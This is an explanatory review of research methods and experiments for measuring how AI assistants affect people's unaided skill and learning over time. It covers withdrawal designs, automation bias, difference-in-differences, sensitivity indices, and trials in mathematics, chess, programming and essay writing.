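# How to Measure the Long-Run Effects of AI Assistance on Human Skill

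## What has to be measured: skill, and the cost of losing the tool

People who work or study with an AI assistant often do better work while they have it, but that doesn't show how their own ability changes over months or years. Psychologists who study learning distinguish performance, which is what a person does during practice with whatever support is available, from learning, which is the change in ability that remains after a delay and under different conditions. Either can change without the other. Most records of AI use concern performance, so anyone who wants to know about skill has to measure it separately.

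Before AI assistants existed, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same worry about process plants and flight decks, where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator stood by to take over in abnormal conditions. Skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching the controls may no longer be an expert. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Automation therefore removes the practice that operators need in order to take over, which they must do when something has gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than an ordinary shift does. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. On this argument, the most successful systems, where people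 rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

A newspaper fact-checker starts using an AI assistant in January (the numbers here are invented). In her first week, she judges 80% of claims correctly with the assistant and 65% without it. By December, her assisted score is 90%. Her unaided score might have risen to 75% because she picked up good habits from the assistant's explanations. It might still be 65% if the assistant has improved and she has not. Or it could have fallen to 55% because she stopped opening sources herself, with improvements in the assistant more than making up for her decline. The assisted score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, because it depends on her ability, the assistant's ability and how she combines the two.

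Experiments have produced all three patterns, at least relative to people without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects several of these experiments. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. In another trial, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that people who had had an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it. These studies differ in task and design, so they do not show which outcome is typical. Usage logs do not show this either because, as Fan points out, they cover millions of conversations but include no test of what the user can do alone.

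### Two contrasts

Write S(p, a) for the average score that a group of people would get after past practice p, with a = 1 if they have the assistant during the test and a = 0 if they do not. Two differences matter:

Effect of prior use = S(AI, 0) − S(k, 0)

Tool-removal cost = S(AI, 1) − S(AI, 0)

Here k is whatever the comparison group did instead of practising with AI. The effect of prior use is the difference in performance between practice histories under the same test conditions. The tool-removal cost is the difference between performance with and without AI at the test, given the same history. The notation is simplified from *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a framework for studying people who check claims with AI help. Trattner calls the effect of prior use the Epistemic Transfer Effect.

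The test items must be new, or the test may measure only memory of answers the assistant gave. Some time must pass between practice and the test, or a short-lived boost will look like a lasting one. The rules on other resources must also match, since a closed-book test and a test with web search measure different abilities even when neither allows AI.

The tool-removal cost measures what the assistant adds at the moment of the test. It rises when the developer releases a better model, even if the person hasn't changed, and goes negative when the assistant makes people perform worse. The measure is easy to overinterpret, partly because of its name, and Trattner warns that a large value is not evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

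Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define nearly the same effect of prior use for settings such as medical diagnosis. Their "skilling effect" compares people who had assistance on every earlier decision and now lose it with people who never had it. Few trials are designed to measure such effects. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

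The two contrasts add up. If researchers measure everything at the same time, then

S(AI, 1) − S(k, 0) = tool-removal cost + effect of prior use

The left side is what an ordinary trial measures when it compares assisted staff with unassisted staff. Suppose the fact-checker would still have scored 65% in December if she had never used the assistant. Her lead of 25 points is then 15 + 10 if she has learned from the assistant, 25 + 0 if her own ability hasn't changed, and 35 − 10 if it has fallen. An ordinary trial would measure 25 points in all three cases.

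Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which the choice of comparison condition, k, changes the conclusion. Some time after practice, people take an unaided test on new claims. Those who practised with AI get 70% right, as do those who practised checking claims without it, while those who spent the time on something unrelated get 60%. The tool-removal cost, measured just after practice, is 20 points, so the assistant gave a large boost while it was available. The effect of prior AI use is zero compared with active practice, but +10 points compared with no practice, which makes the assistant appear to have improved people's skill.

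Both statements are true, and which one is useful depends on what people would do without the assistant. The zero is the relevant figure for a newsroom whose staff would otherwise check claims by hand, and the +10 is relevant for members of the public who would otherwise not check anything. When a study has only one comparison group, readers get only one of these figures, sometimes without being told that a choice was made.

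The example also leaves out people's starting scores. If everyone started at 60%, the AI group gained ten points, but if everyone started at 75%, it lost five, and so did the people who practised by hand. Neither contrast can distinguish these two cases. A difference of zero also has to be estimated precisely, because a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Trattner would accept "equivalent" only when the whole uncertainty interval falls inside a margin that the researchers set beforehand.

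### What a low score can mean

Suppose people who have used AI for a year score ten points below a comparison group on an unaided test. The gap could reflect skill loss, a fall below the person's own earlier level. For example, experienced staff might drop from 70% to 60% while colleagues without AI stay at 70%. It could also reflect forgone learning, skill that people would have gained by practising without the assistant. Trainees might stay at 50% while trainees without AI climb to 60%. The effect of prior use is −10 points in both cases. Bainbridge's former manual operators are at risk of skill loss, and the generation after them is at risk of forgone learning. Both can also occur together, as when AI users slip from 70% to 65% and their colleagues rise to 75%.

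To separate the two, researchers need an unaided score from before the assistant was introduced, on a test of the same difficulty. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible kind of failure, because earlier assessments recorded the skill. There is no such record for a trainee who never learned it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes setting aside some tasks for people to do without AI, and using repeated scores on them to estimate how quickly people lose and gain skill. An earlier score does not show what caused a decline. Unaided detection in Polish colonoscopy clinics fell after AI was introduced, but a fall over time can have other explanations.

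Researchers use the term "deskilling" loosely. Wang and Baiocchi read a negative skilling effect as a sign of it, but the stalled trainees above would produce a negative value even though nobody got worse at anything. The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to retrain veterans or redesign apprenticeships.

A low score may also reflect reduced effort, because people used to quick answers may not try as hard at a task they can still do. Trattner suggests recording time on task, the number of searches, how often people give up, and whether they carry on after a difficulty. Time alone is ambiguous, since experts are also fast. A more direct check is to strengthen the incentive to do well, for instance by paying for correct answers. Effort can return within minutes, whereas a lost skill should take practice to recover, so if the score stays low under good incentives, reduced effort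 becomes a less likely explanation.

People who have just taken over from a machine may also not know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A test that starts someone in the middle of a case with no time to catch up will understate their skill, so a fair test allows for this.

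Automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's wrong advice, appears only while the tool is present. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The same readers produced both sets of ratings, so the drop does not show that they had lost skill. The AI was simulated, and 12 of its 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the size of the drop does not carry over to ordinary practice, though the susceptibility probably does. In a separate trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI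 literacy training, those who received erroneous suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of the bias: commission errors, where people follow bad advice, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the tool did not prompt them. Omission errors are easy to overlook. In a study Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI running on cancers that the AI had missed.

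To detect automation bias, researchers plant wrong advice and missed cases in the assistant's output, then compare people's results with their unaided performance on similar cases. An unaided test alone will not detect the bias. Automation bias also distorts the tool-removal cost, because people who accept the assistant's errors have lower assisted scores, which shrinks the gap between assisted and unaided performance. A small cost may therefore mean that people are skilled without the tool or that they accept its errors.

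A person is dependent on an assistant if they cannot reach the required level without it, whatever the cause. Detecting dependence requires an unaided score and a stated standard. People who score 90% with the assistant and 70% without it are dependent if the job requires 80%, but not if it requires 65%. Losing the assistant lowers their score by 20 points in either case. Someone who never had the skill can be dependent without having lost anything. Dependence is not always a problem, since many people could not do their jobs without a calculator and this is generally accepted.

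Losing skill becomes a problem when the tool may fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that chooses how much practice to pay for while an automated checker helps its staff find errors. In the simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker goes from 99.3% to 21.5%, because practice was no longer worth its cost. These figures come from a model, but they illustrate Bainbridge's argument and show that the loss can happen without anyone being careless. If an organisation counts as dependent when it finds fewer than half of all errors during a failure, only the one with the excellent checker is dependent.

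### Randomisation, difference-in-differences and d′

People who take up AI differ from people who do not, for example in motivation, talent and workload. Randomisation deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance, so that any pre-existing differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones, are due to luck. Measuring the effect of prior use requires randomising whether people practise with AI, while measuring the tool-removal cost requires randomising whether they have access to it during the test. Trattner describes a study of health claims in which everyone in the AI groups judged four claims with the assistant and then four without it. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% with the assistant to 69.2% without it. This 19.4-point drop is consistent with a tool-removal cost, but tiredness or practice may account for some of it because the unaided claims always came last.

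Where nobody has randomised anything, researchers often fall back on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that did not:

Estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

If AI users go from 70% to 66% on an unaided test while others go from 60% to 63%, the estimate is −4 − 3 = −7 points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method requires parallel trends, the assumption that without the tool both groups would have changed by the same amount, here a rise of 3 points. Nobody can observe how the AI users would have scored without AI, so researchers usually check whether the groups' scores moved together beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

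Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, show that assuming two groups would have changed by "the same amount" without exposure requires choosing a scale. In an example adapted from their numbers, the share of people failing an unaided test rises from 5% to 10% in a group that doesn't use AI, and from 35% to 50% in a group that starts using it. If both groups' failure rates would have risen by the same number of percentage points without AI, the second group would have reached 40%, so AI use raised failures by 10 points. If both rates would have risen by the same ratio, the second group would have reached 70%, so AI use lowered failures by 20 points. There is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale.

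They conclude that the method deserves no extra credit for being "quasi-experimental". *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for economists by Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), readily uses that label. The label matters less than whether parallel trends is believable in the case at hand. For skill, the assumption often needs defending, because beginners improve faster than experts and high scorers have little room to improve. Random assignment makes parallel trends hold on any measurement scale, but Renson and Westreich note that simply comparing the groups afterwards is then enough.

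The last tool concerns the score itself. Much of the work that people do alongside AI consists of telling faulty cases from sound ones: tumours on scans, bugs in code, false claims. A hit is a faulty case that the person flags, and a false alarm is a sound case that the person flags by mistake. The sensitivity index combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(5%) = −1.645. Reviewers who catch 50% of faults with 5% false alarms have d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If the same reviewers are told to flag anything remotely suspicious and their false alarms rise to 20%, Gan and Gan calculate that they will catch 78.9% of the faults. Their hit rate has gone up by 29 points, but d′ is still 1.645. In the reverse case, the fall in detection could look alarming, but only the reviewers' caution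 would have changed.

*Dissociating Contributions of the Motor Cortex to Speech Perception and Response Bias* follows up an experiment in which people correctly reported fewer differences between speech sounds after magnetic stimulation of the brain. The earlier experiment had not examined false alarms, where people report a difference that isn't there, so its results could not show whether people heard less well or had become more reluctant to report a difference. Likewise, a study that counts only the faults AI users find cannot show whether a change in that count comes from their skill or their willingness to report faults.

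Gan and Gan also use d′ to look for deference. If a person and a checker contribute independent evidence and the person uses all of it, the squares of their d′ values add. Reviewers with a d′ of 1.645 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 would then reach a combined d′ of 2.99 (the square root of 2.71 + 6.25), which means 91.1% hits at 5% false alarms. Reviewers who fall short of that with the checker running are either duplicating its evidence or failing to use that evidence well, for example because they defer to the checker.

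This takes more test cases than one might expect. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ for these reviewers is about 0.25. A decline from 50% to 40% hits, with false alarms still at 5%, would lower d′ by about the same amount, so a single test of this size could easily miss it. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases when false-alarm rates are low.

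## Taking the assistant away within a single session

The quickest way to estimate the effect of prior use is a withdrawal design. Researchers give some people an assistant for the first part of a session, take it away, and compare their unaided scores with those of people who never had it. A session can be as short as 15 minutes, which makes it practical to test hundreds of people and repeat the experiment with variations.

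*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 online participants in the United States. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems that mostly got harder, from problems like 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them to have OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the other 163 did all 15 alone. The researchers had given the assistant each problem with its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The instructions had said that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Participants in both groups could skip problems and saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

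Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence. They interpreted a skip as a decision not to try, because wrong answers weren't penalized. But pay didn't depend on the score either, so people who skipped finished sooner for the same money.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved: AI | Solved: control | Skipped: AI | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 122 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
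| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in experiment 2 could easily be chance (P = 0.24). The other five differences are statistically significant.

Experiment 1 has a flaw, acknowledged in the paper. It excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. AI users could meet the second requirement by copying the AI's answers, so the rules removed 41 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users, and the remaining controls were probably more skilled than the original group. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the last three problems, putting them back would eliminate the gap, with both groups averaging about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility makes the 16-point gap weak evidence.

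Experiment 2 fixed this with a pretest of three easy fraction problems, which everyone did unaided. The pretest determined who stayed in the analysis, and about 12% of each group dropped out. The controls also got a sidebar, showing worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI users lost the assistant. The gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for arithmetic. It was seven points among people who had solved all three pretest problems. Experiment 3 used the same design with reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and found a gap of 13 points. It had only 168 people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

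The test had only three problems, and in both fraction experiments the first one, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice set. The controls had solved it a few minutes earlier, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, so memory may explain some of their lead on that problem. Experiment 2 also counted skipped problems as wrong, and these account for about three points of the six-point arithmetic gap.

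### Changing the kind of help

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two kinds of assistant in a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. The topics made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics. A control group practised with textbooks and notes, a second group had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, which could give complete answers, and a third had a guarded version that gave hints and held back answers. As already described, students with the ordinary version did better than the control group in practice but worse on the exam. Students with the guarded version scored 127% above the control group in practice and about the same on the exam.

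Both AI groups lost a chatbot before the exam, but only the group with the ordinary version did worse. So losing a chatbot isn't enough to lower people's scores, though losing a source of answers may be more upsetting than losing a source of hints. Students with the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than the students with textbooks, which suggests that practice scores reveal little about learning.

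AI help can produce better results than that when compared with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Scores rose by 17% among those who got explanations written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% among those who got no help.

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the amount of help an assistant gives affects learning. Its 132 participants solved logic puzzles in which a set of clues fixes the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could request help from a simulated AI that was always right, then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object in one group and of three objects in the other. In the final phase, the group with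 the weaker help got fewer positions right per minute than the group with none (P = 0.08), while the group with the stronger help did about as well as the group with none. Wu, Yao and colleagues suspect that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes it repeated information already in the clues. With 40-odd people per group and a P value that high, this is at most weak evidence against a simple rule that more help means less learning.

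The same laboratory then varied the price of help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026). Participants earned one point, worth money, for each puzzle they solved. One group paid 0.1 points per request for help and another paid 0.18. Among 124 participants, those with cheap help made 6.67 requests on average and those with expensive help made 3.33. Between the first and last phases, the score rose by 1.95 correct positions per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This is the order one would expect if help displaces learning, but the difference between the group without AI and the group with cheap help is significant only on a lenient one-sided test (P < 0.10).

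In the final phase, the cheap-help group placed as many objects correctly as everyone else but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. This looks more like the result of less practice than of lost persistence, since people who had lost the will to persist would presumably have answered faster and made more mistakes.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a task closer to paid work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and hadn't been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was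 widest on questions about finding bugs, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the control group running into more errors and having to fix them alone. They left code writing out of the quiz because people can look up syntax, so the quiz measured understanding of the library, and someone could do badly on it and still write working code.

The comparison group is the experiment's weak point. The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the controls seem to have lacked code completion and other ordinary programming aids, so the experiment compared having tools with having none. A pilot gives the objection some support, since controls lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and the researchers added syntax hints before the main study. Adding a third group with a normal code editor and no AI would address the objection. It is less clear that lacking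 code completion would lower scores on a quiz about concepts. If anything, it should have hurt the controls, who scored higher.

It is also hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and after explicit warnings about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If an online experiment only asks people not to use AI, some of the control group probably do, which would tend to shrink the measured effect.

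### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a study of 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, studied an attached report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree, and by 0.83 among the rest.

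Everyone then answered three more questions without the assistant. Less educated participants who had been given access to it earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than their controls. More educated participants who had been given access scored 0.07 higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 13% of the controls appear to have secretly used AI, so the true difference may be a little larger.

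The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the experiments used different kinds of test. Cruces and colleagues asked follow-up questions about the same business problem. The main question asked people to explain the root cause to a boss who hadn't read the email yet, and anyone who remembered the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it. The whole gain came from that question, with none on the two multiple-choice questions about the report. Because nobody had to solve a new problem, Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning". In the fraction, reading and puzzle experiments, most of the test items were new. Both findings could therefore be true of the same person, who might know what was wrong with the cafeteria but be no better at diagnosing the next business.

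The comparison groups also had different amounts to gain from working alone. Liu and colleagues' control group did about a dozen fraction problems with corrections, and that skill improves with practice. Cruces and colleagues' control group wrote a single email, so the AI users missed little training.

Pay may matter too. The Argentine participants could earn up to about US$18 depending on how well they did, including on the follow-up questions, and the puzzle solvers earned money for each solution. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee, and in their experiments people gave up more often. This is only a suspicion, because the studies differ in many other ways, but researchers could easily test it by paying a random half of the participants for correct answers.

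### Why heavy and light users are not comparable

The most striking numbers in this literature come from comparisons within the AI group. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they scored 65% on the test. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it scored 89%. The 24-point gap between the first and last groups doesn't by itself show that asking for answers lowered people's scores.

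Access to the assistant was random, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may have been less confident with fractions, or less interested, than those who ignored it. The non-users scored 89% and the control group 77%, although neither had used any AI. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The non-users must have been better or keener to begin with, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't detect, and those who asked for answers were presumably worse or less keen. The control group contains both sorts of people, but nobody can tell which of its members would have asked for answers.

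Researchers can estimate the effect of using the assistant from the effect of having access to it, if having the sidebar and ignoring it makes no difference. The six-point gap between the randomised groups then comes entirely from the 88% who used the assistant, and the average effect on them is 6 ÷ 0.88, or about seven points. To find out whether answers and hints have different effects, researchers have to randomise the kind of help, as Bastani and colleagues did.

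Matching people on initial ability doesn't solve the problem, because two people can start level and then diverge. In the experiment that varied how much the help revealed, Wu and colleagues paired heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with non-users who had started out equally fast and accurate. At the end, the 24 heavy users placed 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds, against 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for their matches. But someone who fails to find a good strategy during the middle phase will ask for more help and will also do badly later, and in that case slow learning causes the requests. In the laboratory's second experiment, the number of requests had no relation to improvement once the researchers allowed for initial ability. The share of time that people spent thinking before they asked did predict improvement, though the researchers describe this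 only as an association.

Cruces and colleagues found something similar among people who relied heavily on the assistant. Those who spent longer than the median on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations above a reference group on the follow-up, while those who spent less time scored only 0.07 above it. Adjusting for age, education and work experience made little difference. But none of those variables measures how carefully a person reads, and careful reading would help anyone on a memory question, with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%, but only two people were in the group that averaged 86%.

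These comparisons are a good source of ideas about which habits protect learning, but they are nearly worthless as estimates of what would happen if a given person changed their habits. Randomising the price of help is a more promising method, because it changes how much people use the assistant without letting them choose their own group. It needs far more than 124 participants, since a higher price changes most people's behaviour only a little. In that experiment, 33 of the 82 people with access to help never asked for any at either price.

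### From fifteen minutes to a year

Adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so these experiments cannot show skill loss through disuse. A low score right after the assistant is removed can have several other causes. People may be frustrated at losing the assistant. Their reference point may have changed, so that a problem that takes a minute feels slow after a run of instant answers, which is one of the mechanisms Liu and colleagues propose. They may be less warmed up than the controls, who have just done a dozen similar problems by hand. Or they may have learned less. Critics have focused on frustration. flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI* argues that a test at the moment of withdrawal measures people's reaction to losing the assistant, and that the pretest showed their real ability.

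The criticism is fair about the timing, but the pretest was easier than most of the final test and can't show what people would have learned by practising. Researchers could test each explanation by adding something to the experiment.

| Explanation | Addition to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Tell a random half exactly when the assistant will go, and give them a short break afterwards | The gap shrinks for those people |
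| Changed reference point | Ask everyone how long a problem ought to take, and pay a random half for correct answers | AI users name shorter times, and pay reduces their skipping |
| Missed warm-up | Extend the final test from three problems to a dozen | AI users catch up after the first few |
| Less learning | Test everyone again after a delay, when nobody has just practised | The gap is still there |

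Adding two more groups would be especially informative. They would spend the first ten minutes on something unrelated, such as vocabulary questions, one group with the assistant and one without, and then take the fractions test unaided. Neither group has practised fractions, so if the people who had the assistant still skip more, the cause must be something general such as frustration or a changed reference point. If the two groups do equally well, missed practice becomes the better explanation for the original gap. Experiments with this many groups are feasible. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, a registered online trial, has five groups. Four get optional AI hints under different conditions, one gets no hints, and all then take an unaided test on related material.

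Missed practice or less learning fits the results from the guarded tutor in Turkey and the slow but accurate puzzle solvers. Reduced effort better fits the extra skipping among Liu and colleagues' participants, at least when people aren't paid for correct answers.

The answer matters because the explanations have different implications for someone who uses an assistant for a year. Frustration should pass within minutes or hours, and warming up removes the effect of a missed warm-up, so neither gives a reason to expect a bigger gap after a year than after a day. A changed reference point could make the gap grow or shrink over time. Liu and colleagues think the change reinforces itself, since each problem handed to the assistant makes the next one feel more effortful, but people might equally get used to switching between assisted and unaided work. Lost learning can add up from session to session,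 but only while the comparison group is still improving.

Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total effect. At six points a session, a person who would have scored 77% would be down to zero after 13 sessions, which is absurd. But for a beginner with years of improvement ahead, small amounts of forgone learning could add up to a large difference, and a ten-minute experiment can neither show this nor rule it out.

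These experiments apply even less to experienced people. A programmer with 15 years of experience has little basic learning left to miss out on, so the question for her is whether her existing skills will fade while she isn't using them. A single session is too short to show that. Her assistant is probably different too. The assistants in these studies sat in a chat window or behind a button and waited for a request, whereas a coding agent can now do the whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they don't have to write out questions, because composing a question made some of their participants think about the task, but they didn't test this with an agent.

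## Randomised studies that test people again weeks later

Testing people days or weeks after they last used an assistant largely rules out short-lived causes of a low score, such as frustration, tiredness or a missed warm-up. People have also had time to forget, so their scores are closer to the skill they would bring to a new task. Liu and colleagues measured their gaps within minutes of removing the assistant, and such gaps could shrink, persist or grow over the following weeks.

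The delay before the test is separate from how long people use AI. If students use AI for half an hour and take a test a week later, the test shows whether they retained what they learned in that one lesson, but not what months of use would do to them.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). The Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish school trial. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger. They practised at home on an online platform for 12 weeks, for a base payment of $10 and bonuses of up to $150.

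*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the platform, describes the two conditions. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their own level. An alert appeared when a position contained an important opportunity, but it did not reveal the move. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that the move was best or showed the better one and explained it. One randomly assigned group had only these alerts, while the other also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

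Players with the button did better in training games, although the others eventually caught up. Without AI, the players with the button did worse. After 12 weeks, the group with alerts only had improved by 64% and the group with the button by 30%, according to Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Percentage gains depend on the starting score and the scale of the test, so these figures are hard to compare with those of other studies, but the comparison between the two groups is sound.

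Players asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports the final rate as one revealed move in every three or four, which is consistent with 11 requests in a game of about 40 moves. Players told the researchers they knew that asking for this much help was bad for their chess. When asked what they would want in future training, 40% of those who had the button chose no tips.

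Knowledge at Wharton also reports that the gap between the groups remained in tests several weeks after training ended. Frustration at losing the button is therefore an unlikely cause, since it should have faded by then. The article doesn't give the size of the later gap, so it may have narrowed. Both groups improved over the 12 weeks, so the experiment is evidence that players with the button learned less than they would have without it, not that they lost skill.

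Players with the button improved less partly because they played less. They completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. On that assumption, fewer games account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and learning less per game accounts for the other 19. It would be a mistake to adjust for the lost practice, because it is part of the button's effect and might be even greater among players with real jobs and other hobbies.

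Both groups worked with AI, so the experiment only compares answers on demand with hints that the system controls. The researchers also compared participants with club members outside the study, who had no access to the platform, and Glessmer notes that both groups of participants learned more. But nobody randomised who joined, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra practice are probably keener than those who don't. The experiment is good evidence that the button did harm when added to the alerts, but much weaker evidence on whether a player is better off with the button than with no platform.

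Poulidis attributes the lost learning to requests for help on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, because requests on very easy or very hard positions seemed to matter little. Players chose when to press the button, so this finding shares a weakness with the comparisons between heavy and light users in the single-session experiments. His findings about motivation and skill are more reliable because they compare the two randomised groups among players who started out alike. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not.

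Chess suits a long experiment because the tool stays the same. With ChatGPT, Hamsa Bastani says, "the ground is literally shifting under our feet", because the models keep changing. The drawback is that a chess engine's advice is almost never wrong at club level, whereas someone who works with a general-purpose assistant has to catch its mistakes and may keep some skill by doing so.

### One week later and six weeks later

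*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared learning with AI to learning without it. In computer labs at Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students in the AI group could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account already open on their screen. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then took a five-question test unaided. About a week later, 204 of them returned to answer ten new questions and write another essay, again unaided. They had not known there would be more tests.

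The group without AI scored 56.3% on the first test and 49.5% a week later. The AI group was 6.7 points ahead at first and 5.1 points ahead after a week (P = 0.027). Its second essays also scored 0.41 points out of ten higher for both writing and relevance to the question, though the difference in overall quality could easily be due to chance (P = 0.14). The AI group was more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of its 6.7-point lead.

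In the second session, students answered new questions about the topic they had already studied. The results therefore show that students who had used AI knew more about, for example, gene editing a week later, but not whether they had become better at learning an unfamiliar subject. Testing that would have required giving everyone a new topic and no AI.

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* found the opposite after a longer delay. At a Brazilian university, 120 business students each had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half, chosen at random, used ChatGPT, and Barcaui told the rest not to use any AI. About 45 days later, 85 students took a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%.

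The 11-point gap is larger than the design would suggest, because each student prepared only one topic and the test covered all of them evenly. If two of the 20 questions were about a student's own topic, the gap would have been only ten points even if every ChatGPT user had missed both and everyone else had got both right. The groups therefore probably differed on topics they had only heard classmates present, which is a surprisingly broad effect for a different way of preparing one talk. The students weren't tested straight after the talks, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place or forgotten more quickly.

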